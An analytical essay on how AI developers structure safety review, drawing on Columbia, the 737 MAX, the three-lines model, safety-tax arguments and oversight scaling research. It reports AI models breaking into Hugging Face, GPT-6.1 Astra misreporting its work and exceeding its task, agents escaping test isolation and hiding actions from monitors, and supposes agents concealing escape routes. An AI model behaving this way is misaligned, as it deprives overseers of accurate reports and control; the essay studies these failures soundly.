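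The inventor of a safety method needs access to the model while training can still change it. If she is too fond of her own method, that does little harm as long as somebody else checks it. The assessor needs just as much information but should have no preference about the result. The executive needs authority and has to consider more than safety. A company could therefore put its inventors inside the model team and keep its assessors out of it.

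Assessors also have to interpret the standard they judge a model against, which leaves a lot of room for preference. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders asked whether the models had already reached Critical, the level at which the company's rules require safeguards during development. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as arguing that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked. The article also gives a more lenient reading, in which a model might have to exploit a more serious flaw to count as Critical, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. An assessor whose manager has promised a launch date has a reason to prefer the lenient reading.

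### The case for integration

Safety staff can change more if they start early. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains, a team that arrives at the end of development can identify problems, but its colleagues have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model. By then the company's main options are to release the model, delay it or put filters around it.

Finding a fault early also means less training has to be redone to fix it. Suppose a training run takes 90 days, and a badly designed reward starts teaching the model to cheat on day 20. An integrated researcher who notices on day 25 can ask the team to go back to the day-20 checkpoint and lose five days of training. An independent assessor who finds the same fault on day 90 has to ask the team to lose 70 days. A manager is much more likely to agree to the first request, so the integrated researcher may succeed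 where the assessor would meet resistance, even if the assessor has more formal power.

People inside a model team hear about odd behaviour before anyone writes it up, while a separate department may get only the written version. The Next Web notes that a central risk team can become a place "where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had another reason for putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes his memo to staff, in which he wrote that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. If a company releases a model every six weeks and a safety review takes eight, the review of one model ends after the next has been released. Reviewers will always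 be behind unless they start during development.

But short release cycles also put more pressure on reviewers to approve releases. Chen takes the pace as given, whereas a safety department might reasonably conclude that it is too fast.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August, after the merger, OpenAI was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, monitoring more of the process, and spending more computing power on understanding how its systems reason. Chen had promised these changes, but they are weak evidence for the merger because the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability gave OpenAI strong reasons to make them under any structure.

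The previous structure also has a poor record. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The earliest dated from May, when the company still had a Preparedness team and had not yet merged safety with research. It isn't clear whether the safety staff saw these signs, or whether they objected and were overruled.

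### The case for independence

A company usually rewards the head of a model team for finishing good models on time. If safety assessors report to that person, who then controls their promotions and computing power, their work can become biased without anyone being dishonest. For example, suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team accepts any pass but finds a reason to rerun the test after a failure, the model will pass 49% of the time in up to three attempts (1 − 0.8³).

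David Robinson, who used to oversee OpenAI's safety reports, described the deadline pressure there, using the phrase "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

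Robinson blames the company's culture more than its rules, so he might not expect much from changing who reports to whom. But he also wants AI companies to have layers of redundancy, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, so that no single human error leads to disaster. This works only if the layers don't all fail for the same reason.

Suppose half of a company's launches are rushed, and that every launch has equally many serious problems. A reviewer misses 10% of the problems in an ordinary launch and 50% in a rushed one. Two reviewers who both feel the deadline will together miss about 13%, the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. If the second reviewer doesn't feel the deadline and misses 10% in every launch, the two together miss 3%. But if she works so far from the model's development that she misses 40% in every launch, they miss 12%, which is barely better than two reviewers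 who both feel the deadline. Much of the dispute is about whether a real independent department would be more like the first outsider or the second.

Independent staff may also find it easier to refuse. A safety chief who reports to the head of research, rather than to the chief executive, has to bypass their own manager to escalate a disagreement between the two of them. At OpenAI, Glaese is responsible for both sides, so she may settle a conflict between them before her superiors hear of it. But she was previously head of alignment, and may have more influence with the researchers than a safety chief they hardly know.

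Jan Leike made the best-known complaint from a safety leader when he left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that his disagreements with the company had reached a breaking point and that he called for cultural change.

Critics of the 2026 merger can cite what happened to Leike's team as evidence that commercial pressure overrides safety at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence for a separate department, because Leike co-led one and still struggled to get computing power. His team's job was also to invent methods, not to judge products. What happened to it mainly suggests that a separate team needs a budget nobody else can take away.

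### The Columbia accident

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke loose and hit its left wing. NASA's engineers couldn't tell how bad the damage was. They tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

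In its main report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held NASA's organisational culture as responsible for the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. As a result, engineers worried about the wing had to show that it was unsafe, when normally somebody should have had to show that it was safe. The manager who chaired the mission's decision-making team was also due to help run the next launch, which a serious foam problem could have delayed.

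NASA's safety staff attended the meetings, but the board found that they did little to challenge what they heard. Their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and couldn't carry out its own detailed analyses.

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The programme's own engineers would continue to make the shuttle safer, but people outside the programme's management would judge whether it was safe enough.

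Much of this applies to AI companies. They also face schedule pressure, and a model's repeated misbehaviour can come to seem normal if it causes no serious harm, as the foam did. The power over waivers is particularly relevant. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it. There were good reasons to revise a document that dated mostly from 2023, but under an arrangement like the one the Columbia board wanted, people with no stake in a launch would have made the final decision on the new thresholds.

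The comparison is weaker when it comes to the rules such an authority would enforce. The shuttle's original specifications ruled out debris hitting it, so the foam clearly broke a rule, even if managers had stopped caring. Nobody has a comparable specification for how often an AI agent may mislead its user. An independent authority would have to write one, and most of the people who know enough to help work in the companies' research departments. The board's criticism of NASA's safety staff applies here too, since an authority that can't run its own analyses will end up accepting other people's.

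### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, who acted for the regulator while Boeing paid them. The argument for this was much like the one for integrated safety staff. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the FAA didn't have enough people to do everything itself.

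The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

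AI companies give their assessors even less independence than Boeing did. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to a public regulator, while an AI company's assessors usually apply the company's own rules on its behalf. Boeing also had a strong commercial interest in preventing crashes. If pressure could still distort its representatives' judgement, it could more easily distort that of AI assessors when a mistake would harm third parties, such as a company that an AI agent attacks.

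The investigation gives advocates of independence two reasons for caution, however. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so people outside a company can give in to it too. Also, during development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA engineers who should have known about the change didn't. An AI model can change just as much between an early test and its release, and outside assessors who see it only once may miss this.

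In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the representatives more protection. The FAA must now approve the individuals, and their supervisors may not interfere with their work for the regulator. An AI company could similarly keep its assessors next to the model team but have the board appoint them, set their pay and approve any dismissal. The assessors would then have less reason to please the head of research, without losing their access.

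Neither accident shows how often integrated safety work succeeds, because investigators write long reports about disasters, not about faults that an engineer on the model team noticed and fixed.

### The three-lines model

Many banks and other large companies already divide risk management among separate groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, describes three such groups in its Three Lines Model, the current version of which was published in 2020. The first line is the people who make and sell a product, who manage its risks day to day. The second line is risk specialists, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to management.

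In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the three lines of defense model to AI developers. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of the models they build. Staff who specialise in risk, law, security or ethics would support and challenge them, and an internal audit team would independently assess for the board whether the system worked. He expected this to expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management.

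If a model claimed to have finished work it hadn't done, the research team would train it to report honestly. The risk specialists would set the standard, check the tests and object if the model fell short. The auditors would check whether the specialists had enough time, whether anyone had changed the standard shortly before launch, and whether managers had answered the objections. They would not test the model themselves. Management would still decide whether to release the model, but the board would know how managers had reached that decision.

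OpenAI's structure only partly fits this. Saachi Jain's assessors do the work of risk specialists, but she reports to Glaese, who also leads research. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have described an internal audit team that tells the committee how well the assessors perform. Outside evaluators do some of this auditing, for limited periods and on questions they have agreed on with the company.

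The committee became better able to ask hard questions in September 2026, when Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he would serve on it. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, so he should spot a weak safety argument more easily than most directors. But he can only question problems that someone brings to the committee.

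There is little direct evidence that the three-lines model works. Many banks had something like it before the financial crisis of 2008, and it didn't protect them. Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors could find ineffective practices and hear from whistleblowers. It also warns that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. AI companies may find it hard to hire people who understand both auditing and frontier models.

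### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's merged structure faced a public test within three months. In late September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks.

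The model was better in other ways. Jain said it had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had meant to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and was about to hold a developer conference, a type of event where it had announced products before. OpenAI therefore had something to lose by refusing, but it refused while its safety staff reported to research, which shows that this structure does not make refusal impossible.

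A single refusal is weak evidence that a company refuses reliably. If a company stops only 20% of the models it ought to stop, and builds five such models, it still has a 67% chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). A company that stops 80% would almost certainly stop at least one too. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other models its assessors wanted to hold back.

This was also a relatively easy case. A model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is a nuisance to paying customers, so commercial and safety reasons favored the same decision. OpenAI could still offer those customers GPT-6 Astra, and public scrutiny was intense after the Hugging Face incident and several later disclosures. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people, when a rival has just released something better.

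It also matters who made the decision, which is still unclear. If Jain refused and her managers accepted it, the assessors have real influence. If Altman or Glaese decided for their own reasons, the decision reflects those two people more than the structure, and their successors might choose differently. The Next Web pointed out the same gap after OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August.

The refusal may have been narrower than the headlines suggest. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models it uses itself. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal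 testing.

### Which records would settle it?

A company could check both sides' predictions against its own records. If integration works, safety staff would probably find problems earlier and have less to object to at the end. If it mainly weakens safety staff, leaders would probably overrule more of their objections, especially near a deadline.

| Record | If integration works | If model builders have too much influence |
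|---|---|---|
| When staff found each serious problem | Mostly during training | Mostly just before release, or after it |
| Written objections and the replies | Leaders rarely overrule them, and give reasons | Leaders often overrule them, and later incidents prove the objectors right |
| Launches delayed or cancelled | Some involve models that customers badly wanted | Nearly all involve models that would have disappointed customers anyway |
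| Safety tests planned and completed | Staff finish them even when a launch is close | Staff cut them short as the date approaches |
| Careers of people who objected | Much like their colleagues' | More departures and fewer promotions |

No single row is enough on its own. Suppose that in one year, staff at company A file 40 objections, leaders overrule 10, and one of those 10 leads to an incident. At company B, staff file four objections and leaders accept them all, but the company has six incidents that someone on staff had foreseen. B has the worse safety record despite its better record on objections, probably because its staff have stopped objecting. To detect that silence, investigators would have to start from the incidents and ask who knew beforehand.

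Delays need similar care in a count of launches. News outlets variously called the GPT-6.1 decision a delay, a shelving and a cancellation, which are quite different outcomes. A company should also record the launch date it originally planned, since it can avoid ever missing a date by not setting one until the tests are over.

OpenAI's outside assessors will see only some of this. Apollo Research gets records of interventions during training and of behaviour that monitors flagged, according to Mowshowitz, so it may be able to tell when OpenAI found certain problems. But the four claims it is assessing are about whether models work against their developer and whether anyone would notice, not whether managers overruled safety staff. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer's first objection is more likely to be there than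 in a formal document.

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A company could publish yearly counts of objections, overruled objections, waivers and delayed launches without revealing how its models work, and an auditor could check the counts against the company's files. The main obstacle is probably legal. After an accident, lawyers suing the company would look for written warnings that leaders overruled, so a cautious legal department may advise staff not to create these records unless a regulator requires them.

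## When can safety research keep ahead of capability research?

Safety research keeps ahead of a dangerous capability if adequate safeguards are in place before anyone uses that capability. Publishing more papers every year does not guarantee this. The developer is usually the first to use the capability, often before the safeguards are finished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

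To decide whether safeguards are adequate, a developer needs some estimate of the harm that will get past them.

### How fast does the failure rate have to fall?

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × harm per failure

If an agent takes 1 million actions a year, fails dangerously in 0.1% of them and does $100 of damage each time, its expected harm is $100,000 a year. Over the next year, customers give it four times as much work. They also trust it with more important systems, so each failure does twice the damage. At the same failure rate, expected harm would grow eightfold to $800,000. The failure rate would have to fall to 0.0125%, an eighth of what it was, to keep expected harm at $100,000.

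If actions grow by a factor *a*, harm per failure grows by a factor *d*, and the failure rate falls by a factor *r*, then expected harm changes by *a* × *d* / *r*. It stays level or falls only if *r* is at least *a* × *d*. If *a* × *d* is 8 each year, the failure rate after three years must be at least 512 times lower than at the start. This condition is more definite than OpenAI's 2023 statement that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, because it specifies how much progress is enough.

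Keeping harm at the same level is enough only if that level was acceptable to begin with. If $100,000 a year was already too much, the developer has to improve more than eightfold or keep the agent away from some of the work.

Lower failure rates also take more tests to confirm. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Confirming a rate eight times lower, 0.0125%, takes about 24,000 tests, and another eightfold improvement raises the number to about 192,000. A developer could therefore meet the condition for several years while gradually losing the ability to show it.

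The average harm per failure can hide the failures that matter most. If 999 failures cost $100 each and one costs $10 million, a technique that prevents the 999 small ones cuts the failure rate by a factor of 1,000 but reduces the total harm by only 1%.

### A 79-fold improvement in GPT-6 Cyber

When OpenAI gave its cyber models the chance to attack a service outside their permitted scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to Business Today, a fall of about 79-fold. If the number of actions multiplied by the harm per failure had grown eightfold between the two models, the expected harm from this kind of failure would still have dropped to about a tenth.

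The 79-fold figure is less precise than it looks, because a failure rate this low is based on very few failures. If it came from 7 failures in 10,000 tests, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 40-fold to 200-fold, though even 40-fold would be plenty.

A bigger problem is that the tests may not match real use, especially since the model's training included a simulation of the incident that inspired the test. If nine in ten temptations in real use resembled the test, and GPT-6 Cyber did no better than its predecessor on the others, its overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.07% + 0.1 × 5.51%, or about 0.61%, a ninefold improvement. If two in ten were unfamiliar, the improvement would be less than fivefold, too little to offset eightfold growth.

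Harm per failure has probably risen too. A model that is better at exploiting software is more likely to succeed when it attacks the wrong target, and OpenAI raised its rating from High to Critical. If the real improvement was ninefold, expected harm would still rise if customers gave the model five times as much work and each failure did twice as much damage. Monitoring and the instructions OpenAI adds in deployment should reduce expected harm. GPT-6 Cyber may well meet the condition for this one kind of failure, but only real use can confirm it.

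The general model, GPT-6 Astra, has less margin because it only roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious flags. Halving the failure rate offsets a doubling of either use or damage per failure, but not both. If the product of use and damage per failure grew eightfold, expected harm would be four times as high.

Safety research can keep ahead of capability research only if developers have the resources to do it, someone can tell whether it succeeded, and AI speeds it up about as much as it speeds up capability research. If any of these conditions fails, the remaining option is to slow capability research.

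### Can developers afford the safety work?

The safety tax is the extra time, money or lost performance needed to make a system safe. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, asks how this tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful. The tax is S divided by C, where C is the total investment in capability so far and S is the total investment in safety needed at that point, both in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months.

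Some problems have a solution that people can keep applying cheaply once they have found it. Cotton-Barratt's examples are error-correcting codes for noisy signals and fire-resistant materials for buildings. Other problems grow with the technology. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in, so defenders never finish. With some invented numbers, the tax could develop in three ways:

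| Capability investment (C) | One solution costing 50 in total | Safety work that grows with C (S = 0.2 × C) | Safety work that grows faster than C (S = C²/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1,000% |

A developer that looked only at the first row would worry most about the problem that in the end takes the least work to solve. Real problems usually combine these patterns. For instance, particular software flaws can be fixed completely, even though the work of keeping software secure never ends.

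Cotton-Barratt thinks how high the tax peaks matters most to whether companies and governments can coordinate to pay it. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, but if safety ever needed 1,000 times as much investment as capability, paying for it would take very serious coordination. After the peak, he ranks how suddenly the tax rises, how long it stays high and where it settles.

A sudden rise in the required safety tax is hard to meet because the tax applies to total investment, not just to new spending. Suppose a developer has put 1,000 units into capability and 100 into safety, a tax of 10%. If the required tax rises to 40% by the time capability reaches 1,100, the developer needs 440 units of safety. It has to add 340 units of safety while adding 100 of capability, after previously spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability.

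He expects safety to require the most resources somewhere in the middle of a technology's development, when people have to both invent safety methods and apply them. Early on, the technology is too weak to need much protection. By the end, researchers have finished inventing the methods, and people only have to apply them.

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the safety tax for AI peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. He argues that systems about as smart as humans would struggle to threaten humanity's existence, because they would have trouble building an independent power base and an AI company could scan for systems trying to steer it secretly from within. He expects the tax to have fallen by the time of strong superintelligence, because people and earlier AI systems would have worked out most of the theory of supervising such systems.

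The events of 2026 weaken the part about scanning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This suggests that a developer needs to pay for good monitoring well before superintelligence, though it doesn't show that today's models could take over a company. Cotton-Barratt wasn't very confident in his picture and wanted others to challenge it.

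The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own curve. For a well-understood technology the curves are close together, and a little more redundancy makes it much safer. Cotton-Barratt suspects that for AI they are far apart. The same budget might be more than enough or far too little, and the developer may not learn which until it has built the system.

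Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests making a high safety tax affordable by reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. The usual objection to a high tax is that a company paying it on every action will lose to a competitor that doesn't. If a very safe agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for every task multiplies the bill by 20, but using it for 1% of tasks adds only 19%.

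This works only if the company can recognise the dangerous tasks. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that an ordinary agent fails at 1% and a safe agent at 0.01%. Using ordinary agents for all of them would cause about 100 failures, and using safe agents would cause about one. If the company recognises 95% of the dangerous tasks and gives the other 500 to ordinary agents, it can expect about six failures. That is still far fewer than 100, but about five of the six would come from the tasks it didn't recognise. Gooen's idea also does little for a product like GPT-6 Cyber, because most of what its customers ask for is dangerous work.

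### Can weaker overseers judge stronger systems?

Once a system is better than its overseers at the work they are checking, they may miss its failures. Scalable oversight aims to prevent this, whether the overseer is a person or a weaker AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods including debate, self-critique and prover-verifier games, in which one model tries to convince another that its answer is right. Feedback from an accurate weak judge can make the stronger system better at its work, and researchers have already improved strong language models with small specialised verifiers. Better oversight can therefore raise capability too, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

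Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as both sides become more capable. They set up games between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They then rated each model in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then:

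chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance falls to 9%.

Engels and colleagues also needed a measure of general ability, and used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was smart enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, then level off once it played perfectly. They first checked this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 first wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their results roughly followed the expected pattern. The researchers then turned to four games closer to real oversight:

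| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret Mafia player in a group | Guards improved faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, Houdinis didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improved faster than Guards | 10.0% |
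| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

The last column shows the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the system it ultimately has to control. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

Debate's result is the highest in the table but perhaps the least impressive, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random Guard in the other games almost never wins. The pattern in Debate is still promising because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. But this was mainly on a test of common misconceptions, and on one set of yes-or-no questions neither side improved much with capability.

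More capable Houdinis won more often at hiding flaws mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. When Engels and colleagues counted only the working programs, the more capable models were no better at deceiving the Guard, which makes the result less alarming. The programs were short, whereas a real attacker could spread a flaw across many files.

The success rates assume that developers use intermediate overseers when these help. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. All the steps have to succeed. To see why this might help, take a target 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and a game in which a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 800 points. Let each point of general ability add one point of skill for both. With *n* equal steps, the Houdini's lead at each step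 is 1,000/*n* − 800 points, and the chance that every step succeeds is:

(1 / (1 + 10^((1,000/*n* − 800)/400)))^*n*

The chance of success is 24% with one step, 72% with two, and highest with six, at 86%. With ten steps it falls slightly, to 84%, because more can go wrong. If the Houdini instead has the advantage over an equally capable Guard, extra steps only lower the chance of success. Intermediate overseers therefore help most in tasks that already favour the overseer, so researchers should look for such tasks.

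Engels and colleagues compare these odds with the standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance of failure in the oversight games is thousands of times higher.

However, the games are a poor guide to the exact odds in real life. The researchers prompted the Houdinis to misbehave, and talking about an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The success rates also hold only if the trends continue beyond the models tested, which came out in 2025 or earlier. Real oversight might be less successful, especially if models' written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, as Astra's did.

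Developers can also combine oversight with alignment. In the games, the system always tries to defeat its overseer. If a well-aligned system tried in only one of every 10,000 actions and the overseer caught half of those attempts, the failure rate would be 0.005%. Alignment research makes the attempts rarer, and oversight research helps catch more of them. But good alignment may be hard to confirm without good oversight, so a developer can't rely on alignment to make up for weak overseers.

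How often developers take the risk also matters. If each new generation of AI has a chance *p* of permanently escaping control, and a new one arrives every *τ* years, then the chance that none has escaped after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). Engels and colleagues define the control half-life as the time at which this chance falls to 50%. A 10% risk taken once a year gives a half-life of about 6.6 years, while the same risk taken four times a year gives about 20 months. Doubling the time between generations doubles the half-life, even if safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time.

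### Will AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Cotton-Barratt points out that the safety tax rises if developers use AI to automate capability research faster than safety research, and falls if they do the reverse. Suppose safety needs 10% as much effective work as capability. If AI makes each dollar of capability research 10 times as productive but each dollar of safety research only twice as productive, the developer has to spend 50% as much on safety as on capability, instead of 10%. If the speedups are swapped, safety spending only has to be 2% of capability spending.

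One forecaster predicted in a forum post that most areas of capability research would speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecaster scored five areas of each kind on seven factors, such as how much they depend on new insights and how much companies want to automate them. A higher score means that AI could speed up the work more easily. Capability research averaged 6.4 out of 10 and safety research averaged 5.2. Making training more efficient and building the software around agents scored highest, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0.

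Quality of feedback accounts for most of the difference. A researcher trying to make a model cheaper can measure the cost, while someone working on alignment theory may not know whether they are making progress. The capability areas averaged 7.5 on this factor and the safety areas 3.4. Without it, the overall averages would be almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. Safety research has the advantage of depending less on computing power, so extra AI researchers would have less trouble finding the resources for their experiments.

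The scores are mostly one person's judgement after about a week of work, combined with estimates from language models, so they don't establish how large the gap will be. A commenter thought the scores understated how slow capability research could become. Once an AI system can do most tasks that take a week, a researcher needs tasks of that length to see whether a change improved it, and each test may take a long time. Many areas of safety research could still make progress with tasks that take minutes or hours. The author replied that feedback influenced the forecast more than task length or the risk of uncooperative AI did.

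Joe Carlsmith also emphasises feedback in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguishes research that aims to improve a number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that people can check only by thinking about it. AI should be able to help with these roughly in that order. This makes him more hopeful about experimental safety research than about theory. Good experimental results could also help people check AI systems' conceptual work.

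In OpenAI's containment tests in autumn 2026, AI agents tried to break out of isolated environments. This safety work has very clear feedback, because people can check whether an agent got out without understanding everything it did. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them.

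Safety researchers could automate more of their work by creating tests like this. They could build models with known faults for AI researchers to find, for example, or simulated companies in which one AI system tries to evade another. Some of these tools would also help capability researchers, because an automated research assistant built for safety work will often suit capability work too. A developer could limit this by giving its safety staff access to a new model a month before its capability staff.

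Even clear feedback covers only the failures that the AI agents doing the research report. An agent working against its developer could find an escape route and not report it. If two independent teams of agents each find 90% of the escape routes, together they miss about 1%. If both teams are copies of the same uncooperative model, they may hide the same routes, and the second team adds little. People who rely on automated safety research therefore need some of the oversight that the research is supposed to provide.

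Cotton-Barratt thinks good safety research may also need philosophical competence, which he considers less necessary for capability research. He distinguishes a strong form, which covers questions such as the foundations of ethics, from a weak form. The weak form is the ability to reason well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet, such as whether people would regret what an AI system is about to do. He expects systems approaching strong superintelligence to have the weak form, because it is useful and developers can select for it with practice problems whose answers they know.

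Will Aldred, replying to Cotton-Barratt, was more doubtful and put the chance that an aligned superintelligence would by default be competent enough to avoid a philosophical catastrophe at 30–40%. He cited OpenAI's o1, which had improved much more in subjects with clear right and wrong answers than in free-form writing. The two partly agree, because Cotton-Barratt made no claim about the strong form. But his answer concerns systems near strong superintelligence, and he expects the most danger before then, so developers can't count on this competence arriving in time.

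### Can developers slow down when safety lags?

If safety researchers can't reduce the failure rate fast enough, a developer can hold back the growth in use and damage. Suppose the number of actions times the harm per failure grows eightfold in a year of development, but safety researchers reduce the failure rate only fourfold. Expected harm then doubles. If the developer stops building stronger models at that point and its safety research continues at the same pace, the failure rate halves in six months and expected harm returns to its earlier level.

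This assumes that use of the existing models doesn't grow during the pause. If customers double their use every year, expected harm only halves each year, and the pause has to last 12 months. A developer may therefore have to limit deployment as well as training.

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop briefly. In August 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had written its rules for this situation in 2023 so that it would be ready. But this conclusion came from results on a model it had already trained, so part of the response still had to come afterwards.

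OpenAI's summer pause of its largest training run ended, but the company began another pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. For 11 days, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for its frontier models and internal use of them. It made its research environments work without the internet, used teams of agents to look for ways out, fixed those they found, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. Training resumed on 1 October.

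At the example's rate of a fourfold improvement a year, 11 days of safety research would reduce the failure rate by only about 4%. OpenAI could achieve more because it was fixing particular weaknesses in one environment and had a lot of automated help. A short pause suits this kind of problem, but researchers are much less likely to work out in that time how to oversee a system that is better than its overseers at the work they are checking.

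The pause also helped other organisations. OpenAI's agents found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, to run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times reports that someone had fixed the underlying mistake in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but Brotli's maintainers hadn't yet released a new version. They have since released one.

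Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days were enough. OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors," but a route that took more effort may have existed. The day before OpenAI published its account, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

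OpenAI's caution about new capabilities was sometimes brief. It released GPT-6 Cyber, which was rated Critical, five weeks after training resumed. Four days later it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool could make later pauses quicker and more complete by helping a company find the work it needs to stop.

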